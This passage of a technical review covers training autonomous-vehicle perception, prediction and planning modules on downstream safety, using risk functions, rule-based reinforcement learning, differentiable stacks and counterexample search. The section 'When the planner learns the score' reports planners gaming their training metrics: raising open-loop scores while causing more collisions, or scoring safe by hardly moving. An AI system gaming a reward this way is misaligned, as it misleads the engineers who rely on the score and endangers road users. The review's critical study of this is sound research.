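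The term has no effect where every error carries the same risk, since its gradient there is zero. Training examples from such states are also of little use for safety, so Corso and colleagues choose examples with a weight that measures how much perception matters in each state:

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

A state's weight is the risk with the worst perception error minus the risk with no error. The method draws states at random and keeps each with a probability that rises with its weight. A state in which failure is inevitable has a high risk but a low weight, because a perfect estimate wouldn't prevent the failure. The last column of the table gives the weights for the braking example, where the method would mostly collect images from just before the 50 m point and none from 48 m.

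If we measure harm by impact speed, images from 48 m get a weight above zero and return to the training set. Detecting the vehicle at that distance still helps, because the car hits it at 4.5 m/s instead of the 6.3 m/s it would be doing if the detection came one frame later.

### Results for the pendulum and the aircraft

Corso and colleagues tested the loss on the pendulum with 10,000 uniformly chosen training examples and noisy images. Each test run lasted at most 500 steps, or 25 s. Over five training runs, the mean time to failure rose from 234 steps with the ordinary loss to 492 with the risk term. In a separate test of data selection with only 50 training examples, uniformly chosen examples gave 152 steps and risk-weighted examples gave the maximum of 500.

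These results come from the best of five settings of α, and the best setting differed between the two tests. Across all five, the means ranged from 391 to 492 steps for the loss and from 273 to 500 for data selection. Every setting beat its baseline on average, but the weakest data-selection result (273 ± 65) overlaps with the baseline (152 ± 89) within standard error. Performance fell when α was too high. Corso and colleagues suggest that the risk function then becomes too pessimistic, and that if it predicts failure regardless of the perception network's output, it does not reward accuracy.

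The larger test used an aircraft that detects others with a camera and climbs or descends to avoid them. The only error was failing to detect the other aircraft. Comparing the detector's confidence p̂ with a threshold gives no useful gradient. Corso and colleagues therefore blended the two risks:

ρ(s, p̂) = p̂ρ(s, detected) + (1 − p̂)ρ(s, missed)

This rewards higher confidence most where a detection would reduce the risk most.

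Each method was used to train three detectors, each on 10,000 simulated images. The detectors were then tested in 1,000 encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft took avoiding action. The risk-sensitive loss alone reduced near collisions only slightly, while risk-driven data selection reduced them by 33% and the two together by 37%. One likely reason the loss helped less here than in the pendulum task is that a pendulum estimate can err in a safer direction, whereas a detector that doesn't recognise distant aircraft mainly needs more examples of them.

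The detectors' average scores hardly changed on uniformly chosen images. Recall rose from 0.38 for the baseline to 0.39 with both methods, and precision rose from 0.78 to 0.79. The improvement therefore didn't come from reporting aircraft more readily everywhere. This supports the central claim that slightly changing which errors a detector makes can matter more than its average error rate.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the risk weights. The baseline's training images showed the other aircraft at any orientation in the field of view. The risk-driven images used the same ranges of speed and relative heading as the test encounters, most of which were close to head-on. Some of the 33% may reflect training data that looked more like the test. Training on a third set of images, with the same speeds and headings but no risk weights, would show how much of the 33% came from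 that similarity.

Corso and colleagues claim no safety guarantee and recommend further testing and validation before anyone uses such a detector. They also left false detections out of the aircraft's risk, reasoning that these reduce efficiency but don't cause collisions, though for a car false detections are a safety problem too.

### Learning from broken rules

A risk function requires a model of how the system moves, with few enough variables to solve. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, instead run the whole car in the CARLA simulator and train the detector on the rules the car breaks. They use four rules:

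- **Collision:** the penalty is the square of the car's speed on contact.
- **Clearance:** the penalty is the shortfall below a simplified RSS distance.
- **Unnecessary braking:** the penalty is the deceleration when the road ahead is clear.
- **Progress:** the penalty rises when the car accelerates too little on a clear road.

The controller is ordinary hand-written code, and engineers can't differentiate through it or the simulator. A policy gradient avoids the problem. Let s be the camera image, a the list of objects the detector reports, π(a | s) the probability the detector gives to that list, and R the reward for the run. Then

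∇J = E[Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) R]

where J is the expected reward. Training samples detections at random, observes how the run turns out, and makes the detections that led to high rewards more likely. The only derivative is that of the detector's own probabilities.

Fan and colleagues change this in practice. When a wrong detection leads to a rule violation, they replace it with the correct box and class and weight the update by the size of the violation. When the rule reward is used alone, a wrong detection that breaks no rule produces no update. The method is close to ordinary supervised training with the simulator setting the weight of each update, and it still needs correct labels.

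The experiments compared training on a perception reward alone, a rule reward alone and a mixture of the two. The perception reward depends on overlap with the true boxes. All training took place in clear weather, and the tests used a different map. In the table, "relevant" objects are those in the car's lane and travelling in the same direction.

| Training reward | Total violations, clear | Total violations, fog | Accuracy on relevant objects, clear | Accuracy on other objects, clear |
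|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 105.6 | 479.3 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Rules only | 76.5 | 129.4 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Rule reward reduced the total by 28% in clear weather and 73% in fog. It also improved accuracy on the objects that the rules cover but lowered it somewhat on the rest.

Fan and colleagues give no error bars and don't state how many test runs the totals cover, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to chance. Most of the gap in fog comes from the collision rule, which scored 303.6 with perception reward and 47.4 with rule reward. Contact at 16 m/s adds 256 to that score in a single time step, so if the figures are sums, one crash could account for the whole difference in the collision score.

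Other results also suggest noise. In clear weather, the mixed reward raised accuracy on relevant objects from 0.54 to 0.78 but reduced violations by only 3% and slightly worsened the collision score. In fog, the rule reward raised accuracy on the other objects from 0.05 to 0.40, although the rules give no direct signal about them. That improvement can't come from concentrating on relevant objects. Training was also brief, with less than 17 minutes of simulated driving in total (20 rounds of five runs, each with 100 steps of 0.1 s).

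The rules also consider only objects ahead of the car in its own lane, so a cyclist about to swerve into the lane or a fast car in the next lane counts as irrelevant until it enters. Accuracy on these objects fell in clear weather. The controller only accelerates and brakes, so the tests never penalise a miss that would matter during a lane change. The clearance rule also sets the car's response time to zero. At 20 m/s it would require only 40 m of clearance, but the car needs 50 m to stop.

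### Gradients, simulators and the fixed controller

Both methods work with a controller that engineers can't differentiate, but they obtain their training signal differently.

| | Risk function | Rule-based reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | From a smooth approximation of the risk | From the probabilities of sampled detections |
| Simulation | A model of the state and controller, plus labelled images | A full simulator that renders images as the car drives |
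| Coverage | Every state and error on the grid | Only what happens during the runs |
| If the controller changes | Recalculate the risk and retrain | Repeat the runs and retrain |

For the pendulum, Corso and colleagues fitted a small neural network to the risk table because their software couldn't easily differentiate the table itself. *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (Shah, Wang and Wilder, 2022) uses a related idea outside robotics, replacing a hard-to-differentiate optimiser with a learned loss. In three resource-allocation problems, the learned loss outperformed hand-made substitutes.

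The risk function is better suited to rare failures. It assigns a risk to missing the stalled vehicle seven times in a row even if this never happens in simulation, whereas 17 minutes of driving may not include such a failure for a policy gradient to learn from. Rule-based learning is better suited to complicated scenes, since it needs no grid of states and can include dozens of kinds of vehicle and pedestrian. Neither method removes the need for realistic images, because a detector can learn to recognise the simulator's lorries and still miss real ones.

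Fan and colleagues assume that the controller breaks no rules when it receives the true objects, so that they can attribute every violation to perception. They prove that their controller meets this assumption as long as the set of objects ahead in the lane doesn't change from one step to the next. When another car cuts in, the proof no longer applies, and their method may penalize the detector for a crash that perfect perception wouldn't have prevented. The risk function doesn't require this assumption, because an unavoidable crash adds the same amount to the risk whatever the perception error.

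If the planner is a neural network, engineers can pass its gradients into perception. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, tested whether this helps a robot that moves among people using lidar. They trained three versions of the same stack. In the first, gradients from the driving reward reached the perception module. In the second, perception kept training but only on its own labels, and in the third it stayed frozen. The success rate was 94.2% with the reward gradients, 94.9% with labels only and 95.1% with frozen perception. With the reward gradients, the robot stayed more than 0.5 m from everyone for 90.1% of its path, compared with 88.2% for labels only and 87.9% for frozen perception, but it ran out of time more often. These differences are small, and the paper doesn't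 report how much results varied between training runs.

The benefit may be greater when perception is poor. In *Blocksworld*, a block-stacking task, *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026) compares frozen perception with perception that planning gradients adjust during planning. Both produced 100 valid plans out of 100 from clear images, but from blurred images frozen perception produced 59 and adjustable perception 83. The test measured plan validity, not safety, but it suggests that benchmarks with clear images could hide the value of such gradients.

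### Overfitting to one planner

A detector trained on the consequences of its errors may suit one planner and work worse with others. The braking car's planner keeps braking after one report, so later misses carry no risk and the risk term does nothing to prevent them. If engineers switch to a planner that waits for two consecutive reports, those misses become risky. A detector that has learned to report vehicles as slightly too close could also make a more cautious planner brake far too early.

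Learned modules adapt to each other. In *Perception Imitation* (2023), planners performed better in CARLA when they trained and drove with the same source of perception. *Enhanced Robot Planning and Perception through Environment Prediction* (2024) reports a benefit from training a map-prediction module through a fixed planner. It attributes the benefit to patterns that help with choosing actions as well as predicting the map. Those patterns might not help a different planner.

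One reply is that a module's requirement depends on the planner anyway, so engineers who replace the planner must reassess the car whichever loss they used. Recalculating the risk function is quick (under 10 s for the aircraft), but retraining takes about 11 hours per detector. An ordinary accuracy term in the loss also limits how far the detector can specialise. The aircraft detectors' precision and recall stayed stable, which suggests that the term had this effect there.

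Engineers can also leave the planner out of the loss. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, give each pedestrian a criticality κ between 0 and 1, based on distance and on the earliest moment at which the car and the pedestrian could collide. If p is the probability that the detector gives to the correct answer, the loss is

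−c(1 − p)^(2 − κ) ln p

where c is a constant. For a pedestrian whom the detector recognises with p = 0.9, raising κ from 0 to 1 makes the loss ten times larger, so training continues to improve detections that the usual version would treat as good enough.

Recall on critical pedestrians rose from 0.881 to 0.906 for one detector and from 0.918 to 0.950 for another. The test set contained only 159 critical pedestrians, so the detectors found about four and five more of them, respectively. Weighting by distance alone gave the same recall but lower precision. This resembles the earlier finding that average precision with a simple distance weighting predicted collisions better than a comparison of plans did.

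Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, add a loss that gives more weight to the part of each object nearest the car. They tested it in SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, in an open-loop test on recorded nuScenes data. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but the standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5.

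This loss helps mainly at close range. For an object 4 m long whose centre is 10 m away, the strongest version gives the near edge about five times the weight of the far edge. For the stalled vehicle at 62 m, the ratio is about 1.3. The loss also corrects the position of detected objects but doesn't penalise missed detections, which are the braking car's main problem. A loss that doesn't use a planner is easier to reuse, but it can't account for this car's need to brake by 50 m.

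*Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a model to estimate risk using pairs of locations around the car, each labelled to show which location is riskier. The loss penalises the model for ranking a pair wrongly. Engineers therefore don't need to define an absolute risk score, but the learned risk still depends on how they label the pairs.

The most direct check is to repeat the test with a different planner. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) does this for a different training method, which aligns a driving model's visual features with those of a large pre-trained vision model. The driving score rose by 5.4 points with one planner and 10.9 with another. Neither Corso and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues report a test with a second controller. For the braking car, engineers could train one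 detector with the planner that brakes after a single report and another with the planner that waits for two, then test each detector with both planners. The objection would be right if each detector caused fewer collisions than an ordinary one only when paired with the planner it was trained with.

Engineers can also leave the detector unchanged and adjust how the vehicle uses its output. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models perception errors statistically and designs the controller to remain stable despite them. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) replaces each estimate with the riskiest safe state that could have produced it, while the vehicle is moving. If the bound on perception errors holds, the vehicle provably stays within its safe set, a guarantee that retraining alone doesn't provide. A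 loose bound makes the car more cautious, because it must often act as though the stalled vehicle were closer than it is.

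## Training prediction and planning on downstream safety

A detector has a true answer to learn, such as a stalled vehicle in the lane 62 m ahead, but a prediction module usually doesn't. If a pedestrian is standing on the kerb at 62 m instead, and such pedestrians step into the road in 5% of encounters, the right forecast is a distribution (5% crossing, 95% staying), but each recording shows only one outcome. Engineers usually train the module by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability it gives to the recorded outcome. This penalises some dangerous mistakes very lightly. A forecaster that puts the chance of crossing at 1% has an average loss of 0.24, against 0.20 for the correct forecast of 5%.

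The car's plan also affects what other road users do. Whether the pedestrian crosses may depend on whether the car slows down, but a recording shows only how the pedestrian responded to the human driver. Two methods from 2022 train forecasting models on the consequences of their forecasts, but both avoid this problem by assuming that other road users don't react to the car.

### Weighting forecasts by their effect on control

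McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, keep the likelihood loss but give each road user a weight. The weight depends on how much a wrong forecast of that person would change the car's controls:

1. Run the planner on everyone's recorded future path, which gives the control u.
2. Draw K forecasts for road user n. For each one, run the planner again with that forecast in place of n's recorded path, which gives the control ûₙ,ₖ.
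3. Set the weight to the largest difference, wₙ = maxₖ |u − ûₙ,ₖ|.
4. Train the module to maximise Σₙ wₙ log q(yₙ | x), where q is the probability it gives to the recorded path yₙ after observing the past x.

The planner only has to run forwards, so it doesn't need to be differentiable. Suppose the pedestrian ahead of the braking car stayed on the kerb, but one of ten forecasts has them stepping out, which would make the planner brake at 5 m/s². That pedestrian's weight is then 5. A pedestrian behind the car gets a weight of zero, because no forecast of their path changes the controls.

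McAllister and colleagues tested this in CARLA on a road where pedestrians sometimes cross without warning. The car had to cover 200 m, and they ran 100 episodes with each forecaster. The weights reduced collisions from 11 with plain likelihood training to one, and all the other episodes succeeded in both cases. The average displacement error rose slightly, from 2.09 to 2.14 m. Using the average difference in step 3 instead of the largest gave seven collisions, and training on the control error alone gave 14. Another version doesn't need the planner because it takes its weights from a network that imitates the car's driving. It had nine collisions, compared with 11 for its own baseline.

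The drop from 11 collisions to one is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a rival method that weights errors by the planner's gradient had only four collisions, and 100 episodes are too few to tell whether the difference between one and four is due to chance.

The weights also distort the forecast's probabilities. In the kerb example, a pedestrian who crossed almost always gets a high weight, while one who stayed gets a high weight only if at least one of the ten forecasts predicts a crossing. A model flexible enough to fit the weighted data would predict about an 8% chance of crossing instead of 5%. This bias may be sensible for safety, but the experiment favoured it because McAllister and colleagues made pedestrians cross more often in the test than in training.

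The method can also overlook a hazard when two pedestrians cross side by side. Replacing one pedestrian's path still leaves the other in the road, so the car brakes either way and both pedestrians get a weight of zero.

### Passing the planning cost back to the forecast

Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues (2022), in *DiffStack*, make the planner and controller differentiable, so that the cost of the final trajectory can train the forecaster directly. The loss has three parts:

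L = α₁L_pred + α₂L_plan + α₃L_ctrl

L_pred is the standard forecasting loss. L_ctrl is the "hindsight cost", which scores the final trajectory against the paths that other road users actually took. It sums penalties for closeness to others, distance from the goal, straying from the lane and control effort.

L_plan trains the planner's choice between candidate trajectories. The planner normally picks the lowest-cost candidate, but this choice has no useful gradient, so in training it gives candidate n a probability proportional to exp(−βCₙ), where Cₙ is the candidate's cost and β sets how strongly the probabilities favor lower-cost candidates. L_plan is the negative log of the probability assigned to the candidate that had the lowest cost in hindsight. The controller then smooths the chosen trajectory, and gradients pass back through the equations that define the controller's optimum.

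Karkus and colleagues trained the forecaster on nuScenes and measured planning cost relative to that of a planner that ignores the nearest vehicle. The difference, in hundredths, was −1.61 with standard training, −1.86 with DiffStack and −2.25 with perfect forecasts. DiffStack therefore increased the benefit of forecasting by 15.5% without making the forecasts less accurate. A simpler method, weighting errors with Ivanovic and Pavone's planning sensitivity, gave −1.77, more than half of DiffStack's improvement over standard training.

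Leaving out L_pred gave almost the same cost (−1.87) but a much worse fit to the distribution of outcomes. The planner's cost doesn't depend on how uncertain each forecast path is, so it doesn't train the module to estimate that uncertainty correctly. Rare hazards also have little effect on the cost, because the collision penalty depends on the average distance to the forecast positions, weighted by their probabilities. If the pedestrian has a 5% chance of being in the car's path and is otherwise 3 m away, the average is 2.85 m, almost the same as if they were certain to stay on the kerb.

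In the closed-loop tests, the car drove for 10 s among vehicles that followed their recorded paths. Costs are again in hundredths, relative to ignoring the nearest vehicle, and lower is better.

| Closed-loop cost | Standard training | DiffStack | Perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −8.21 | −8.20 | −8.54 |
| Lane keeping | 8.91 | 4.84 | 3.34 |
| Control effort | 0.18 | −0.99 | −1.08 |
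| Total | 0.87 | −4.37 | −6.30 |

DiffStack made the car swerve less to avoid things that didn't happen, but it didn't reduce the collision cost. Even perfect forecasts would have reduced it only slightly, because close encounters are rare in ordinary driving data. The experiment is good evidence that a forecaster can learn from a downstream cost, but not that this training makes the car safer.

In another test, Karkus and colleagues shifted all the forecasting targets by 1 m to simulate a mismatch between modules. Standard training performed worse than ignoring the other vehicle, while DiffStack still reached −1.61. *MIND-Stack* (2025) extended differentiable training to a whole stack, from sensor input to drive output, and ran it on a real vehicle platform.

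### Using a forecast to shrink the region to avoid

A forecast can also make the worst-case Hamilton-Jacobi game less conservative by limiting the other driver's options, as in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020). These limits change from moment to moment, unlike Leung and colleagues' limits, which describe how responsible drivers behave in general.

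Li and colleagues sorted about 4,300 pairs of acceleration and turning rate, taken from forecast paths, into six driving modes, such as "left turn" and "deceleration". Each mode has its own range of accelerations and turning rates. Because each solution takes hours, the researchers solved the game for each mode in advance and stored the results as tables. While driving, the car forecasts the other vehicle's path, identifies the mode and looks up the value for the current positions and speeds. A safety controller takes over if the value isn't positive. A seventh table, with worst-case limits, covers forecasts that fit none of the six modes.

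Suppose the braking car is following another car, both at 20 m/s, and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The braking car needs 50 m to stop and the front car needs 25 m, so the required gap in the worst case is 25 m. If the forecast caps the front car's predicted braking at 6 m/s², its stopping distance becomes 33.3 m and the required gap shrinks to 16.7 m. A gap of 17 m then counts as safe, but if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the braking car hits it at about 9 m/s.

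The margin therefore holds only if the forecast does. Li and colleagues put the probability of safety at

p_safety = p_predict × p_mode

where p_predict is the probability of the forecast path and p_mode is the probability that this path belongs to the chosen mode. With values of 95% and 90%, the guarantee covers only 85.5% of cases, even with perfect sensing and a perfect vehicle model. The mode probability also comes from a geometric formula rather than from how often drivers stayed within a mode, so the product isn't a measured failure rate. The worst-case table doesn't fill the gap, because the car uses it when a forecast is unusual, not when a forecast is wrong.

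The simulations couldn't test this weakness because the other car always drove exactly as forecast. Over six test cases at an intersection and a roundabout, Li and colleagues counted 55 approaches to within 1 m without a safety controller, two with the worst-case controller and four with the forecast-based one. In five of the six cases, the forecast-based controller pushed the car less far from its planned path on average than the worst-case one did. In the sixth, it steered the car towards a kerb, and a separate controller for avoiding kerbs then pushed the car further off course.

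### Safety terms in the training of planners

Planners choose the car's motion, so engineers can train them for safety more directly. The simplest way is to add terms to the imitation loss. A collision loss penalises a planned path for coming too close to another road user's recorded path. An occupancy loss penalises it for entering areas that the model predicts will be occupied. The gradients of both are easy to compute, but these losses usually evaluate a single plan in open loop.

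Reinforcement learning can use a score that has no gradient. The planner proposes several trajectories for each scene, a program scores them with a formula such as NAVSIM's, and training makes those that score above average more likely. Guan and colleagues consider this most useful alongside imitation learning, for learning about interaction and recovery from mistakes.

In *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report closed-loop results from before and after such training. They rewarded their planner using the NAVSIM score, human ratings of trajectories and closeness to recorded driving. They tested it on 916 scenarios in AlpaSim, a simulator that generates new camera views as the car leaves the recorded path. The car left the road in 24% of scenarios before the training and 12% after. The reward didn't include AlpaSim's score, so the improvement wasn't just a result of training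 on the test metric.

The same training reduced progress along the route from 54% to 48%. Close encounters that were the car's fault fell only from 12% to 11%, and didn't fall relative to the distance covered. Total close encounters rose from 38% to 41%. The planner got better at staying on the road, but there is little sign that it got better at avoiding other vehicles.

Other gains are smaller or harder to attribute. In *DriveAnchor* (2026), fine-tuning on a reward raised the mean closed-loop score on the nuPlan benchmark from 74.27 to 74.74, and 215 more of the 21,082 internal test cases passed. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), trained on rewards for safety and progress, had a collision rate more than 20% below those of other learned planners in the Waymax simulator. The comparison is between different systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

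### When the planner learns the score

Training a planner to raise a score may not make it drive more safely. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, found a clear case of this while adapting a published planner to a new vehicle in a new city. They first trained it to imitate local human driving, then used reinforcement learning on a score for each complete planned trajectory. They tested each version on 90 four-second events in a simulator that generates the camera video. The original planner had failed an open-loop test in half of these events.

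| Training | Open-loop score | Success | Collisions | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then trajectory score | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then score for executed driving | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Score for executed driving, no imitation | 0.693 | 84.8% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

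Training on the trajectory score produced the best open-loop score and the worst closed-loop success rate in the table. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a mismatch in timing, since the score covers the whole planned trajectory but the car follows only the first 0.53 s before it plans again. After this training, the first part of each plan was 0.70 m/s faster than the car's current speed. Such an error barely affects the score. Speeding up the first part of a human trajectory by 1 m/s changed it by less than 0.001. In closed loop, though, the error repeats with every new plan. If these errors added up, the braking car would go from 20 to 22.8 m/s in four plans and could no longer stop for a vehicle that it first sees at 62 m.

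The fall in success from 84.4% to 78.1% is a difference of about six events, so it would be weak evidence without the speed measurements. It also didn't recur when Zhu and colleagues repeated the training on NAVSIM data, where training on the trajectory score raised the success rate from 88.3% to 89.6% and reduced collisions from 4.4% to 3.1%. Training on a score for complete trajectories can therefore improve success and collision rates, but a better score doesn't establish that those rates have improved.

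A planner can also do well on a safety score by hardly moving. DriveWAM, one of the planners that Zhou and colleagues compared in AlpaSim, covered only 35% of the route but had a better at-fault score than their own planner (0.53 against 0.37). It often stood still and had close encounters in 56% of scenarios, but most of those encounters don't count toward the at-fault score. Training on that score alone could reward such behavior, though this result doesn't prove that DriveWAM learned to exploit the score.

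Human ratings have a similar problem. Training raised the Qwen-Drive-1.0 planner's average rating by 0.50 on the scenarios whose ratings served as the reward, which put it above the human drivers' average. On scenarios it hadn't trained on, the rating rose by only 0.13.

### Remedies

Zhu and colleagues' main remedy is to score the path the car drives instead of the path it plans. They let the planner drive through several rounds of planning and update the car's speed and position each time. The camera images still come from the recording, which makes a run about 19 times faster than generating new video. The change in scoring alone raised the success rate from 78.1% to 94.4%.

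The second remedy anchors plans to human driving by reducing the reward when the first part of a plan changes speed more than human drivers do. It brought the success rate to 95.2%, a difference of less than one event. The initial imitation training mattered more. Without it, the same reward cut the original planner's collisions from 4.4% to 0.7% but raised stalls from 10.0% to 14.1%, the trade-off between safety and progress that critics of such scores expect.

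Other projects use different anchors. Zhou and colleagues add a reward for staying close to the recorded path. In one test, this cut the average distance from that path from 2.24 to 1.27 m, while the human rating fell from 8.68 to 8.45. *AXE* (2026), a report on an entry in an AlpaSim driving challenge, penalises the KL divergence between the new planner and the one trained by imitation. An anchor limits how much the planner can exploit a faulty score, but also how much it can improve on human driving.

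A planner trained on a safety score can still break rules the score omits, even if it is also trained to resemble human driving. The AXE planner chooses among 8,192 fixed trajectories based on collision avoidance, staying on the road, progress and similarity to human driving. Its training labels don't include traffic lights, so it can run a red light, as the AXE report acknowledges. Zhu and colleagues' score includes traffic lights, stop signs and giving way at crosswalks, and breaking any of these rules reduces the whole score.

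The simulated traffic is harder to fix. If other vehicles only replay their recorded paths, a car that brakes for a pedestrian may be hit from behind by a vehicle that would have slowed down in reality. Counting these collisions trains the planner not to brake, but if all rear-end collisions are ignored, it isn't penalized for braking too hard. A planner trained among simulated drivers who always give way would be rewarded for cutting in. Zhu and colleagues' method doesn't solve this, because the other road users in its recorded images can't respond to the car.

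*CausalDrive* (2026) trains a planner in a learned simulator where other vehicles respond to it, and reports far fewer ghost collisions than with replayed traffic. Its trained version of the DiffusionDrive planner scores 90.7 overall on NAVSIM, compared with 88.1 for the original in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. The paper presents the trained planner's time-to-collision score of 94.7 as a safety gain, but the same comparison lists 94.7 for the original too. NAVSIM also replays recorded traffic, so neither the overall score nor the time-to-collision score can show whether the planner learned to handle drivers who react to it. A fairer test would run the planner among simulated drivers built separately from the ones it trained with, and measure both its collisions and its progress.

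## Finding failures of the whole system and retraining on them

The training methods described so far require engineers to decide in advance what makes an error dangerous and to express it as a risk function, a weight or a score. Engineers can instead run the complete system until it violates its safety requirement. A concrete scenario in which this happens is called a counterexample. Engineers search for counterexamples, find out what they have in common, change a module or its training data, and search again.

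### One round of the loop with a taxiing aircraft

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes one round of testing and retraining for an experimental Boeing version of TaxiNet. Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates scenarios, runs them in a simulator and records the robustness value of each run. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the runway's centre line. Many tests started up to 8 m away, so Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft 10 s to get within 1.5 m and then required it to stay there until the end of a 30 s run. They varied the time of day, cloud, rain, starting position and heading.

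In about 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement 55% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Plotting robustness against each variable revealed three patterns:

- The aircraft did badly in the dim light of early morning.
- It veered off the runway about 1,450 m along, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear.
- On clear afternoons its performance rose and fell irregularly.

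The afternoon failures were puzzling because the images were bright and clear. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appears in the images shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

They then replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and reran the counterexamples. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the failures came from the network and not the steering controller. They retrained the network on new image sets of the same size as the original.

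| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of the test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. But most of the improvement came from a more varied training set, which engineers could have made without finding any counterexamples. The new images also came from the same scenario generator as the tests, so the network was trained and tested on the same kinds of conditions. Concentrating on the weak spots added only three or four percentage points, and performance got worse along the rest of the runway.

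In a further experiment, Fremont and colleagues continued training the 82% version with 20% more images. It met the requirement in 85% of runs when the extra images covered all conditions. The figure stayed at 82% when the images came from a distribution that VerifAI had learned to concentrate on failures, and fell to 73% when they showed only the intersection. Counterexamples were very useful for diagnosis here, but adding more of them to the training data did not reliably improve the system. Fremont and colleagues describe TaxiNet as a prototype and consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system.

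### Searching only where perception matters

Random testing worked because TaxiNet failed in almost half its runs. With a better system, engineers would spend most random runs on scenarios that end safely, including many in which a perception error would make no difference. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, exclude those scenarios first:

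1. Simulate the system with a perfect classifier and record the starting conditions from which it meets the requirement.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the conditions that are safe in the first case but not in the second. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty.
4. Search this region for images that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Run the whole system on those images to see which errors break the requirement.

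Suppose the braking car also has a radar that detects everything within 30 m. Engineers then need to search for camera errors only between 15 m/s and about 22.5 m/s, because the radar alone is enough at lower speeds and even a perfect camera isn't enough at higher ones.

Dreossi and colleagues tested a similar design, an emergency braking system with a 30 m radar and a camera for anything farther away. They generated pictures of a car on a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness, because a 1000 × 600 colour image has 256^1,800,000 possible values, too many to search directly. They tried 1,000 evenly spread combinations on AlexNet, a standard image classifier, which tended to miss cars in the middle of the road.

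At 27 mph with the obstacle 45 m away, a dim picture of a car in the middle of the road led to a collision, with a robustness of −23.9. With the car moved to one side, the classifier recognised it and the robustness rose to 9.1. At 28 mph and 50 m, the system misclassified a picture but still stopped in time. A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car 4.9 m away, but this error was harmless because the system relies on the radar at that distance.

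This method produces a list of counterexamples. Dreossi and colleagues note that one can't expect to prove such complex systems correct. They suggest the same decomposition could support a proof if engineers could verify the two simplified systems and cover the whole region of uncertainty, but leave this to future work.

### Computing the states that lead to failure

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) searched over the aircraft's states instead of its images. For TaxiNet, a state consists of distance from the centre line, distance along the runway, and heading. They placed a 101 × 101 × 101 grid over these states, rendered the camera image at each point, and recorded the steering command that the network and controller produced. They then computed a Hamilton-Jacobi value function for this fixed controller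 instead of the best possible one. A negative value means that the aircraft will leave the runway from that state, and the images along its path are the ones to inspect.

Chakraborty and Bansal repeated the calculation with perfect perception. If a state was unsafe only with the real network, the failure was due to vision. In most of these states, the aircraft was near the runway's edge and pointing outwards, where the camera sees little of the runway.

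In a later version, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) added time of day and cloud, and trained a DeepReach network to approximate the value function. The calculation used about a million samples and took 15 hours, most of which went to rendering and processing images. They estimate that simulating a full run from every sample would have taken 70 days.

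Some of the failures were hard to guess. From one starting point in the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied successfully from the same point. Chakraborty and colleagues also found states where a large perception error did no harm and others where a small one sent the aircraft off the runway. Searching only for the largest perception errors would therefore have missed some failures and included harmless errors.

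They added images from unsafe states on one runway, labelled with the true position and heading, to the original training set and retrained the network. The volume of unsafe states fell by 20%, and the average estimation error on a second runway fell by 10%. But some states on the second runway that had been safe became unsafe, and the aircraft still failed in situations that the added images didn't include, such as another runway merging from the right.

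Second, they left TaxiNet unchanged and trained a separate classifier to recognise failure images while the aircraft is moving. When the classifier flags an image, the aircraft slows down slightly, and it stops if the warnings continue. This reduced the unsafe share of states from 25.75% to 14.83%, a cut of 42%. The classifier was about twice as effective as retraining, but it makes the aircraft slower.

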